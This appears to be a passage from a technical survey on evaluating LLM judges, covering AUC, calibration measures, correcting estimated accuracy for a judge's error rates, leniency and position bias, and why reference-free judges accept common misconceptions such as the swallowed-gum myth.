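When interpreting a judge's AUC, the source of the labels matters as much as the source of the answers, especially whether the labeller is the judge itself or a closely related model, and how often people agreed with its labels on a sample. The exact score, such as a normalised P(True) or a rating from 1 to 5, and the treatment of ties also matter. A judge that rates every answer 4 has an AUC of 0.5 if each tie counts as half a win, but a program that wrongly counts each tie as a full win would report 1.0.

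When there are several answers per question, evaluations should report the within-question AUC alongside the pooled one. They should also state how many questions it covers, since a question whose answers are all true or all false can't contribute. With only one answer per question, a baseline that uses only the question gives some protection. Bulut built one from the benchmark's difficulty rating, the topic, a few counts such as the length of the problem, and the name of the model. It predicted success with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.85 when the model's early internal signals were added. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.054 to 0.167. Bulut calculated it by problem instead of by answer because answers to the same problem are not independent.

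A usable statement about a hypothetical judge might read: "Normalised P(True) had a pooled AUC of 0.91 on 2,000 answers to 200 questions, with half the answers true and ties counted as half. Within questions, the AUC was 0.62 over the 140 questions that had both true and false answers. The pooled AUC was 0.20 when the only false answers included were the 50 misconceptions, and 0.95 with the other 950 false answers. Two people labelled every answer using sources." A reader could use this judge to filter out invented details but would need another to catch misconceptions.

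## Calibration, acceptance thresholds and correcting a judge's error rates

The AUC depends only on the order of a judge's scores, but their size matters when someone reads 0.8 as an 80% chance that an answer is true. A judge is calibrated if 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are true, and likewise for every other score.

### Two measures of calibration

Evaluators usually sort the answers into bins of similar scores, then compare each bin's average score with its share of true answers. The expected calibration error (ECE), which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes as the most common measure in deep learning, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

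ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share true in bin b − average score in bin b|

The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared distance between each score s and the outcome y, which is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (s − y)²

Lower is better for both. Here is an invented judge with 100 answers in three bins:

| Score | Answers | True answers | Share true | Gap | Added to ECE |
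|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.07. For the Brier score, each true answer scored 0.9 adds 0.01 and each false one adds 0.81, and the average over all 100 answers is 0.201. Only 0.007 of that comes from the gaps in the table. The other 0.194 comes from true and false answers sharing the same scores, so the Brier score is also higher when a judge fails to separate them.

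The ECE has no such penalty. If the judge had given all 100 a score of 0.64, the overall share of true answers, its ECE would be 0 and its AUC 0.5, but its Brier score would rise to 0.230.

Srey and colleagues found a real case of this when they compared ten methods of scoring 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. Their own method, a likelihood contrast, compares the probability a model assigns to a statement under a prompt for factual statements with the probability it assigns under a prompt for non-factual ones. The table gives averages over all languages for four of the ten methods.

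| Scoring method | ECE | Brier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood contrast | 0.115 | 0.241 | 0.689 |
| Normalised P(True) | 0.206 | 0.269 | 0.694 |
| Plain P(True) | 0.339 | 0.379 | 0.591 |
| Probability of the statement itself, rescaled | 0.129 | 0.264 | 0.567 |

The likelihood contrast and normalised P(True) rank statements about equally well, but normalised P(True) has nearly twice the ECE. A judge that always answered 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25, and only the likelihood contrast scores lower than that on average.

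Its lowest ECEs were in Hindi and Thai, at 0.060 and 0.064, compared with 0.158 in English. But its AUC was only 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai, compared with 0.78 in English, and the Brier scores for Hindi and Thai were both just under 0.25. In those two languages the scores had bunched near the middle, which kept the calibration error low but made them of little use for telling true statements from false ones. Instruction tuning and a chat-style prompt together had a similar effect, lowering the ECE from 0.140 to 0.088 and the AUC from 0.736 to 0.652. All the models were fairly small, so the figures may not hold for bigger ones.

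### Perfect calibration with every misconception accepted

If a judge gives a score of 0.9 to 100 answers, of which 90 are true and 10 are misconceptions, it is perfectly calibrated at that score. But any threshold that accepts the 90 true answers also accepts the 10 misconceptions. The Brier score for these answers is 0.09, and it would be the same if the 10 false answers were errors of another kind.

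Grouping answers by the kind of question is fairer than measuring calibration on the misconceptions alone, because any group of answers chosen for being false will look overrated. If 12 of the 100 answers reply to questions that invite a misconception, and 2 of those 12 are true, then 17% of the answers scored 0.9 are true on those questions, compared with 100% on the rest. Someone who mostly asks about folk medicine will get a share of true answers close to 17%, which an average over all 100 answers would not show.

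Differences in difficulty can also make calibration errors cancel out. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercial models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. Pooling the two partly offsets these errors, so a low ECE may only mean that the test set's mix of easy and hard questions happened to balance them.

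### Measured scores

Judges are often poorly calibrated in published tests. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), the confidence that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, stated in its verdicts on claims had an ECE of 0.37 on SciFact, 0.20 on part of FELM and 0.40 on HoVER. Confidence based on consistency had lower errors of 0.30, 0.17 and 0.27, but these are still large for a number meant as a probability.

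A model that grades its own answers also tends to overrate them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when they were presented as the user's and up to 60% when they were presented as the model's.

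Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers use judges' confidence without checking that it is calibrated. The check needs only a score and a correctness label for each answer, and they point out that most benchmarks already provide both.

### Recalibration and the choice of a threshold

If a judge's scores are off in a regular way, labelled answers can repair them. The usual method fits a simple curve that turns each raw score into a better one. Two common curves work on the odds, s/(1 − s), or rather on their logarithm, the logit:

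- temperature scaling: new score = sigmoid(logit(s) / T)
- Platt scaling: new score = sigmoid(a × logit(s) + b)

The labelled answers determine T in temperature scaling, or a and b in Platt scaling. With T = 2, temperature scaling takes the square root of the odds. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, so the new score is 0.75. A score of 0.1 becomes 0.25, and 0.5 stays the same. This suits a judge that is overconfident at both ends. Platt scaling can also shift all the scores up or down, and a downward shift suits a judge that is too lenient.

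Curves like these keep the answers in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, and in the gum example the misconception still ranks above the plain true answer.

With calibrated scores, choosing a threshold becomes a matter of costs. Let p be the probability that an answer is true. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false acceptance), and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × (cost of a false rejection). Accepting is cheaper when

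p > cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection)

If showing a user a false answer is nine times as bad as withholding a true one, the acceptance threshold for calibrated scores is 0.9. With uncalibrated scores, that threshold could correspond to almost any trade-off.

### Why a calibration fails on a new mix of answers

A calibration describes a judge together with a particular set of answers. The easiest way to see this is to change nothing but the share of answers that are true. Let a judge accept 90% of true answers and 10% of false ones, and give it 1,000 answers at a time:

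| Share true before judging | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Share true among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 10 | 99% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but an accepted answer goes from almost certainly true in the first row to almost certainly false in the last. So a judge that works well on a generator's easy questions can be a poor filter on its hard ones, where fewer of the answers are true.

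A judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is true by the judge's true acceptance rate divided by its false acceptance rate. If it accepts 90% of true answers and 10% of false ones, this factor is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so even odds become 9 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become even. If the false answers to some question are misconceptions that the judge accepts 90% of the time, the factor is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and acceptance is no evidence that an answer is true.

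Srey and colleagues measured the effect by varying the share of false statements from 10% to 90%. The ECE of their likelihood contrast rose from about 0.1 on the balanced set to 0.4 at the extreme. When they corrected for the real share by adding the log odds of a true statement before applying the sigmoid, the ECE fell to as low as 0.04. In a hypothetical case, a statement that scores 0.8 when half of all statements are true should score 0.31 when a tenth are. The correction is easy to compute, but it requires knowing the share of true statements, which is often what the evaluator is trying to find out.

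A new task can also change how scores relate to truth. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) ran 1,176 tests in which they fitted a recalibration curve on one task and applied it to another. The tests covered 13 judges and eight tasks, including school mathematics, trivia, summaries and code. In the main experiment, the raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 of a judge that always answers 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the old task had a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted on only 16 labelled answers from the new task.

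Afrin and Shihab found that the difference in the share of true answers between the two tasks was a weak predictor of the recalibrated error. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 with a second generator. They also prove that this difference can be useless as a warning sign. Suppose a judge scores half the answers 0.75 and half 0.25, and both scores match the share of true answers on the old task. On the new task, 25% of the first half and 75% of the second half are true. Each task has the same overall share of true answers, 50%, so the difference is zero, but every score is off by 0.5 on the new task.

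No method can guarantee a correction from unlabelled answers alone unless it makes assumptions about the new task, because two tasks can produce identical scores but have different correct labels. The practical advice is to label a few answers from the new task. The experiment was small, with 24 test answers per task and mostly judges of up to 9 billion parameters, though it included Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its exact rates therefore deserve less weight than the proofs.

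### From the share accepted to the share true

Benchmarks often measure only how many answers are true, and the usual estimate is the share that the judge accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how far off this estimate can be and corrects it with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

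Let θ be the share of answers that are true and p the share that the judge accepts. Let q1 be the true acceptance rate and q0 one minus the false acceptance rate. Every accepted answer is either a true one that the judge rightly accepted or a false one that it wrongly accepted, so

p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (q0 + q1 − 1) × θ + (1 − q0)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

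θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

With q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7 and 60% of answers accepted, θ = (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If 500 of 1,000 answers are true, the judge accepts 450 of them and 150 of the 500 false ones, for a total of 600, or 60%.

This judge's raw figure is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are true and too low when more are. The two kinds of error cancel at exactly 75%. Raw figures therefore make weak generators look better than they are and strong ones worse, which shrinks the differences between them.

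The correction still works when the share of true answers changes, provided that q0 and q1 stay the same. Estimates based on the share of true answers among those the judge accepted or rejected don't have this advantage. In a labelled set where half the answers are true, 75% of the answers this judge accepts are true, as are 12.5% of those it rejects. In a new batch where only 10% are true, the judge accepts 36%. Reusing the 75% and 12.5% would give an estimated true share of 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.125 = 35%. The correction gives the right share, (0.36 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 10%.

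But q0 is an average over kinds of false answer, so it depends on their mix. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true answers, 10% of ordinary false ones and 80% of misconceptions. If misconceptions are 5% of the false answers in the labelled set, the judge's false acceptance rate there is 13.5%. On a benchmark where half the answers are true and half the false ones are misconceptions, the judge accepts 67.5% of the answers. The correction turns this into a true share of 71%, when the right figure is 50%. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating q0 and q1 separately for groups such as short and long answers. The same could be done for questions that invite misconceptions, given enough labelled examples.

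### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The corrected figure inherits uncertainty from three places: the sample of judged answers (n), the labelled false answers used to estimate q0 (m0), and the labelled true answers used to estimate q1 (m1). Its standard error is approximately

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues make it more accurate for small samples with small adjustments, such as counting one extra success and one extra failure in each of the two labelled groups.

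For the judge in the example, with 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the corrected interval runs from about 39% to 60%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 57% to 63% and miss the true value of 50%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations with these error rates, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true share, except at a few values of that share, while corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

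Judging more answers would hardly narrow the interval, which would still be 18 percentage points wide with unlimited judged answers and the same 200 labels. Lee and colleagues say about 200 labels are enough for an interval shorter than 10 points, but for a judge that accepts 30% of answers. With that acceptance rate and these error rates, the estimated true share is zero, and the interval is shorter because it can't extend below zero.

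It may be better to estimate the share of true answers from the labels alone. A person who labels 200 randomly chosen answers and finds half of them true has an interval of 7 points either way, against 9 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues calculate when the judge is worth using, assuming unlimited judged answers and equal values of q0 and q1. Both values have to exceed about 0.85, and even at 0.9 the judge only helps if the share of true answers lies between 17% and 83%. Many judges in published tests fall short of this standard. Using the same labels for many evaluations reduces the labelling needed for each one, but that requires the judge's error rates to stay the same from one generator to the next.

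### One correction for two generators

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Two generators, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning and chose an option. The judges saw the reasoning without the chosen option and decided whether it led to the correct one. Fiedler used a third of the questions to estimate the judges' error rates and the rest for testing.

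Gemma was the better generator on the biology questions by 4.8 percentage points. The table shows what an evaluator would have concluded with Mistral Large as the judge. The corrected figures are medians over repeated resampling, so the gaps don't match the columns exactly.

| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gap in points | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 | |
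| Share accepted | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 | −17 to −8 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
| Corrected with each generator's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 | −64 to +53 |

Using one set of error rates for both generators made a wrong result much worse, and it still looked statistically significant. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave a gap of −21.8 points in the same row, with an interval from −34 to −12.

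The cause was a large difference in the true acceptance rate. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. When two generators share one correction, the formula for the gap simplifies to

corrected gap = (p_A − p_B) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J, a standard measure of test quality that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts true and false answers at the same rate. J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so the shared correction could only divide the gap of −12.7 by 0.38. Dividing by a positive J never changes the gap's sign. J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, which is why separate corrections gave an interval too wide to use.

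Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the share of true answers in each generator's labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust that share, giving worse judges less weight. Its estimate of the gap was +14.9 points, which has the right sign but is three times too large.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each generator and distrusting a shared correction if the values differ. This check would have given a warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the two values were statistically indistinguishable for both judges. The generators' true accuracies in mathematics differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared corrections put Gemma behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

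A raw comparison of acceptance rates can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large accepted 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, although only 33% and 31% were correct. Both rates were about 39 points too high, so the two-point gap between the models was almost exactly right.

The experiment may exaggerate the judges' errors because the truth label came from the chosen option, while the judges graded the reasoning. A judge that rejected bad reasoning would be counted as wrong if that reasoning happened to reach the right option. The algebra doesn't depend on this, and anyone comparing generators still needs labelled answers from each one, which removes much of the reduction in labelling that made a shared correction attractive.

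### The bias towards acceptance

In many tests, judges make far more errors of one kind than the other. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then judged all the feedback. People checked the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

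Overall accuracy did not show how often judges accepted invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted everything would have been right 92.5% of the time, while one that accepted 96% of valid feedback and rejected 25% of invalid feedback would have been right 90.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

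A simple majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, with 95.5% of the valid feedback still accepted. About a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught them.

Jain and colleagues had more success estimating how much of each generator's feedback was valid. They used the same equation as Lee and colleagues, once for each pair of generator and judge. This gave them 196 observed acceptance rates from which to estimate 42 unknowns, which were the true share of valid feedback for each generator and two error rates for each judge. Without any human labels, the fit reproduced the judges' bias and was off by as much as 15.8 percentage points. With labels for five generators, the largest error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. The method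 assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every generator, which held well enough here but failed badly in Fiedler's biology test.

These rates may not carry over to current fact-checking, because the judges were assessing feedback on code rather than factual claims, and they date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. However, a similar imbalance appeared on factual questions in the MMMLU sample described earlier.

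Leniency also affects numerical ratings. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate the preferred and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts, each response by itself. On a scale from 1 to 10, the preferred responses often averaged above 8, and some judges gave even the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. Judges rate most responses highly when they have nothing to compare them with, so even a threshold of 7 would pass a large share of the rejected responses.

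Bunched ratings also produce ties. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B rated the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same rating in 42.5%. The wider scale reduced ties to 27.1% of pairs.

Girrbach and colleagues got finer scores by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. If the judge assigns 0.5 to a rating of 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 9, the score is 7.7. Averaged over several benchmarks, this raised accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points. Finer scores give an evaluator more choices of threshold, but they don't make a lenient judge strict. The study measured general quality as rated by GPT-4 or people, and factual accuracy is only one part of that.

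### Consistent verdicts can be consistently wrong

The ratings in that study also varied from run to run. At a moderate level of randomness, even the most stable judges gave their own most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Averaging repeated judgments or turning the randomness off reduces this noise, but doesn't affect errors that recur every time.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured retest reliability and position bias in about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges, including several released in early 2026. Retest reliability is how well a judge agrees with itself when it sees the same pair of answers again. Position bias is how far the first position's share of wins is from one half when each pair is shown in both orders. Two judges had a retest reliability above 0.95 but a position bias above 0.10. They were Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a bias of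 0.125, and Qwen 3 8B, with a bias of 0.192, which means that one position won about 69% of the time across both orders.

Most of the newer and larger judges were less biased, with a bias of 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.4 still had a bias of 0.083. The usual order swap removes this error because the evaluator knows what to vary.

Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement with people overstates a judge's ability, since some agreement happens by chance. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.51. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the raw figure excluded cases that people had called a tie. The choice of benchmark also affected rankings. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench,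 whose labels record which answer is objectively correct.

A misconception is harder to expose than position bias. A judge that has learned the false claim that swallowed gum stays in the body for years may accept it on every run and in either position. The judge would then show perfect retest reliability and no position bias on that question, and sampling its verdict 20 times would give a confidence of 1.0, so only a label from outside the judge would reveal the error.

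## Why judges accept common misconceptions

A reference-free judge can check an answer only against what it learned in training, which consists mostly of predicting text that people wrote. People write down what they believe, so this text often contains common misconceptions, usually stated as fact.

A small calculation shows how prediction turns popularity into probability. Suppose that 70% of the passages about swallowed gum claim that it stays in the body for years, and 30% say that it passes through. If a model gives the first claim a probability of p, its average loss on these passages is

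−0.7 × log p − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

If 70% of the training text on a question repeats a misconception and 30% states the true claim, a language model's expected loss is lowest when it gives the misconception a probability of 0.7. A model that gave the true claim more than 0.3 would predict the text less well. The loss is the same whether a claim is common because it is true or because people keep repeating it.

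Judging whether an answer is true is a different task from continuing a text, and models can do better at it. Some passages call the gum story a myth, and a model can learn from them that the claim is popular but false. In the comparison by Srey and colleagues, normalised P(True) separated true statements from false ones better than the statement's bare probability did. But asking the model helps only if it has learned the correction. If corrections are rare in the training text, or the model is too small to retain them, its judgment depends mostly on how familiar the claim is.

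### TruthfulQA and falsehoods learned by imitation

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known account of this problem, distinguishes two causes of false answers. One is that the model has not learned a skill such as multiplication well enough. GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. A larger model should make fewer such errors. The other cause is that the training text makes a false answer likely. Such an answer is called an imitative falsehood, and a model that learns the text better should produce it more often.

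TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, using questions that some people would answer wrongly. Questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right were dropped, which left 437, and 380 similar ones were then added without being tested on the model first. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes.

The 2021 results are old, but they established the pattern. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest model in a family was generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which collects tasks that larger models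 do worse on, classifies this result as unwanted imitation.

Another possible explanation is that the questions contain wording that confuses large models, since they were selected in a way that left many that a large GPT-3 had failed. Lin and colleagues tested this with questions that had the same syntax but didn't touch on a misconception, and larger models did better than smaller ones on those.

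They also ran a multiple-choice version that is close to reference-free judging. They compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer in a list of true and false ones, without having it write an answer. Larger models did worse on this version too, and none was significantly better than random guessing.

Because human grading was expensive, Lin and colleagues trained a judge model called GPT-judge. They fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 22,400 labelled answers to the TruthfulQA questions. They wrote 6,900 of these answers themselves, and the rest were model answers that people had labelled. On answers from models left out of the training data, GPT-judge matched the human labels 90% to 96% of the time.

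This accuracy doesn't show that a judge can recognise misconceptions by itself. The test held out models but not questions, so GPT-judge had been trained on labelled true and false answers to the same questions it was grading. A judge is much less equipped to recognise a misconception that nobody has labelled for it.

Researchers still use TruthfulQA, but *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on its original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) released a new version in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* and recommended its two-option format. That format still contains surface cues. *Judging by the Cover* describes a simple statistical model that tells its true answers from its false ones without seeing the question, using six features such as length, hedging and whether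 the answer opens with a negation. True answers to this kind of question often deny something, so a judge that merely favours denials could look well informed.

### Judging questions the judge cannot answer

TruthfulQA mainly tested generators. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether a judge's verdicts depend on its own ability to answer the question.

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, such as how a two-year telephone lease affects a set of accounts, and gave each a full reference answer. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after correcting the benchmark's reference answers. Six models from 2024 then answered all 200 questions. Three annotators judged each of the 1,200 answers, marking it incorrect if it contained any error. The researchers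 left out the 14% on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models also served as judges. In one task they marked single answers correct or incorrect, and in the other they chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. They did both tasks three times: with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with a human-written one. The researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly, so they could separate its judgments on those questions from the rest.

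The table shows agreement with the experts on the paired task, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The last three columns cover only questions that the judge itself got wrong.

| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered incorrectly, no reference | Answered incorrectly, own answer as reference | Answered incorrectly, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
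| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge agreed less with the experts on questions it had itself answered incorrectly, and Phi 4 did no better than guessing. Having the judge write its own answer first and check against it did not help on these questions, because its own answer was wrong.

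The last column suggests that only a small part of the drop occurs because the questions a model gets wrong are harder, and answers to them are harder for anyone to grade. When GPT-4o could see the correct solution, its kappa on the same answers rose from 0.30 to 0.83. So it was able to compare answers, and it graded poorly without the solution because it did not know the correct answer.

Grading single answers was harder. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 (with a wide margin of error) on those it couldn't. With a human reference, these rose to 0.59 and 0.81.

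With a human-written reference, even a weaker judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, sometimes gave better verdicts than GPT-4o did without one. Using GPT-4o's answers as references also helped. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer and 0.69 with the expert's. A person still had to confirm that GPT-4o's answers were correct, and Krumdick and colleagues found that a slightly wrong reference can be worse than none.

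On average, the judges also accepted more incorrect answers when they had written those answers themselves. The difference was particularly large when they had no reference answer or used one they had written. A model grading its own work is the extreme case of a shared error, because any false belief that produced the answer can also lead the model to accept it.

These results support only part of the explanation for misconceptions. Most of the questions test calculation and professional knowledge rather than popular beliefs, so many of the judges' failures were probably calculation errors or missing knowledge. A judge that lacks a fact should perform near chance, while one that has learned a misconception should do worse than chance when one of the two answers states it, because it will choose that answer every time. *No Free Labels* doesn't separate the two cases.

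### Known answers rated with and without the key

Guerra and colleagues wrote a rubric that tells judges to give misconceptions the lowest grade. They tested how well judges apply it when the judges have to decide what is true. They took 500 questions from each of three benchmarks: TruthfulQA, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. For every question, their four small judges rated the correct answer and one wrong answer, once without the answer key and once with it.

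| | Without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Difference | 1.59 | 3.30 |

The key doubled the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers. Without it, wrong answers averaged 2.32 on a scale where a clear falsehood should get a 1. If the judges had given only 1s and 5s, a third of the wrong answers would have got full marks. They probably also gave ratings in between, so the true share may well be lower.

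Giving the judges the answer key raised their ratings of correct answers more than it lowered their ratings of wrong ones. This is partly because benchmark answers are often only a few words long, and the judges sometimes misread them. The judges with the key were also instructed to rate whether an answer was consistent with it, which is easier than rating whether the answer is true.

The audit also reports a rise from 73.3% without the key to 97.5% with it, but two versions of the paper define this percentage differently. In one, it is the share of correct answers rated 4 or 5. In the other, *The Evaluator Is Part of the Experiment*, it is the share of questions on which the correct answer outranked the wrong one. The average ratings are the same in both versions, so they are safer to cite.

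These averages don't measure how often judges accept misconceptions. They pool all three benchmarks, and two of those contain ordinary exam questions, whose wrong options aren't necessarily things people believe.

Another part of the study gives figures for TruthfulQA alone. Four generators answered each question, read a discussion among six speakers, and answered again. In one condition all six speakers endorsed the correct answer, and in another they all endorsed the same wrong one. The generators' answers got worse after they read discussions endorsing the wrong answer. After reading that "Good morning, Mr. Magpie" wards off the bad luck of seeing a single magpie, one generator recommended the greeting and dropped its earlier remark that the belief is a superstition.

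A classifier trained for TruthfulQA, similar in purpose to GPT-judge, gave the revised answers an average truth score of 0.91 after correct discussions and 0.71 after wrong ones. The four reference-free judges, which did not see the discussions, gave average ratings of 4.50 and 4.30. If a fifth of the answers had dropped from a 5 to a 1, in line with the classifier's scores, the average rating would have fallen by 0.8 instead of 0.2. The comparison is rough because the classifier makes mistakes, many answers mixed truth with falsehood, and the two sets of figures come from different versions of the paper. Even so, it suggests that small judges miss much of the loss in truthfulness when an answer moves towards a misconception.

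### What repeated sampling can detect

When no key is available, a common substitute is to ask the generator the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, is a careful version of this idea. It has three steps:

1. The generator answers the question several times, with some randomness.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
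3. The score is the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p × log p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

The grouping matters because "it passes through" and "your body gets rid of it" are the same answer in different words, and a comparison of the wording would count them as a disagreement. Here are four invented sets of ten answers to the gum question, with natural logarithms:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
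|---|---|
| Ten different invented enzymes | 2.30 |
| Seven say it passes through, three say it stays for years | 0.61 |
| All ten say it passes through | 0 |
| All ten say it stays for years | 0 |

High entropy correctly identifies the invented enzymes. But the last two rows have the same score, although the answers in one are true and those in the other are false. The misconception even scores better than the second row, where most answers are true. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors and did not claim that it would detect falsehoods a model had learned consistently from wrong training data.

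Voting among samples has a similar limit, because adding samples makes whichever answer the model already favours more likely to win. If the generator states the misconception 60% of the time and the truth otherwise, the misconception wins a vote among five samples 68% of the time and a vote among 25 samples 85% of the time. If it states the misconception only 40% of the time, the truth wins at those same rates. The same holds for repeated verdicts from one judge.

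### Panels of judges and shared errors

A panel of different judges can catch a misconception that repeated samples from one judge can't, because another model may have learned the correction. How much the panel helps depends on whether the judges make different mistakes.

Suppose a judge sees 100 false answers. Ten are misconceptions, each of which it accepts with 90% probability, and it accepts each of the other 90 with 10% probability. Other judges have the same rates, and their errors are independent within each kind of answer. A panel accepts an answer if most of its members do.

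| Number of judges | Misconceptions accepted (of 10) | Other false answers accepted (of 90) | Overall false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 18.0% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 2.5 | 12.2% |
| 9 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 10.1% |

Larger panels accept fewer false answers overall because they filter out ordinary errors, but they accept slightly more misconceptions than a single judge would. With nine judges, almost every false answer the panel accepts is a misconception. Three judges accept 12.2% of the false answers, compared with the 8.6% we would expect if all errors were independent.

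Adding one well-informed judge isn't enough if a majority decides. If one of three judges accepts misconceptions only 10% of the time and the other two accept them 90% of the time, the panel accepts 83% of them. Requiring all three to agree would lower this to 8%, but if each judge accepts 90% of true answers, the panel would accept only 73% of those. Jain and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they rejected an item if four of 14 judges objected.

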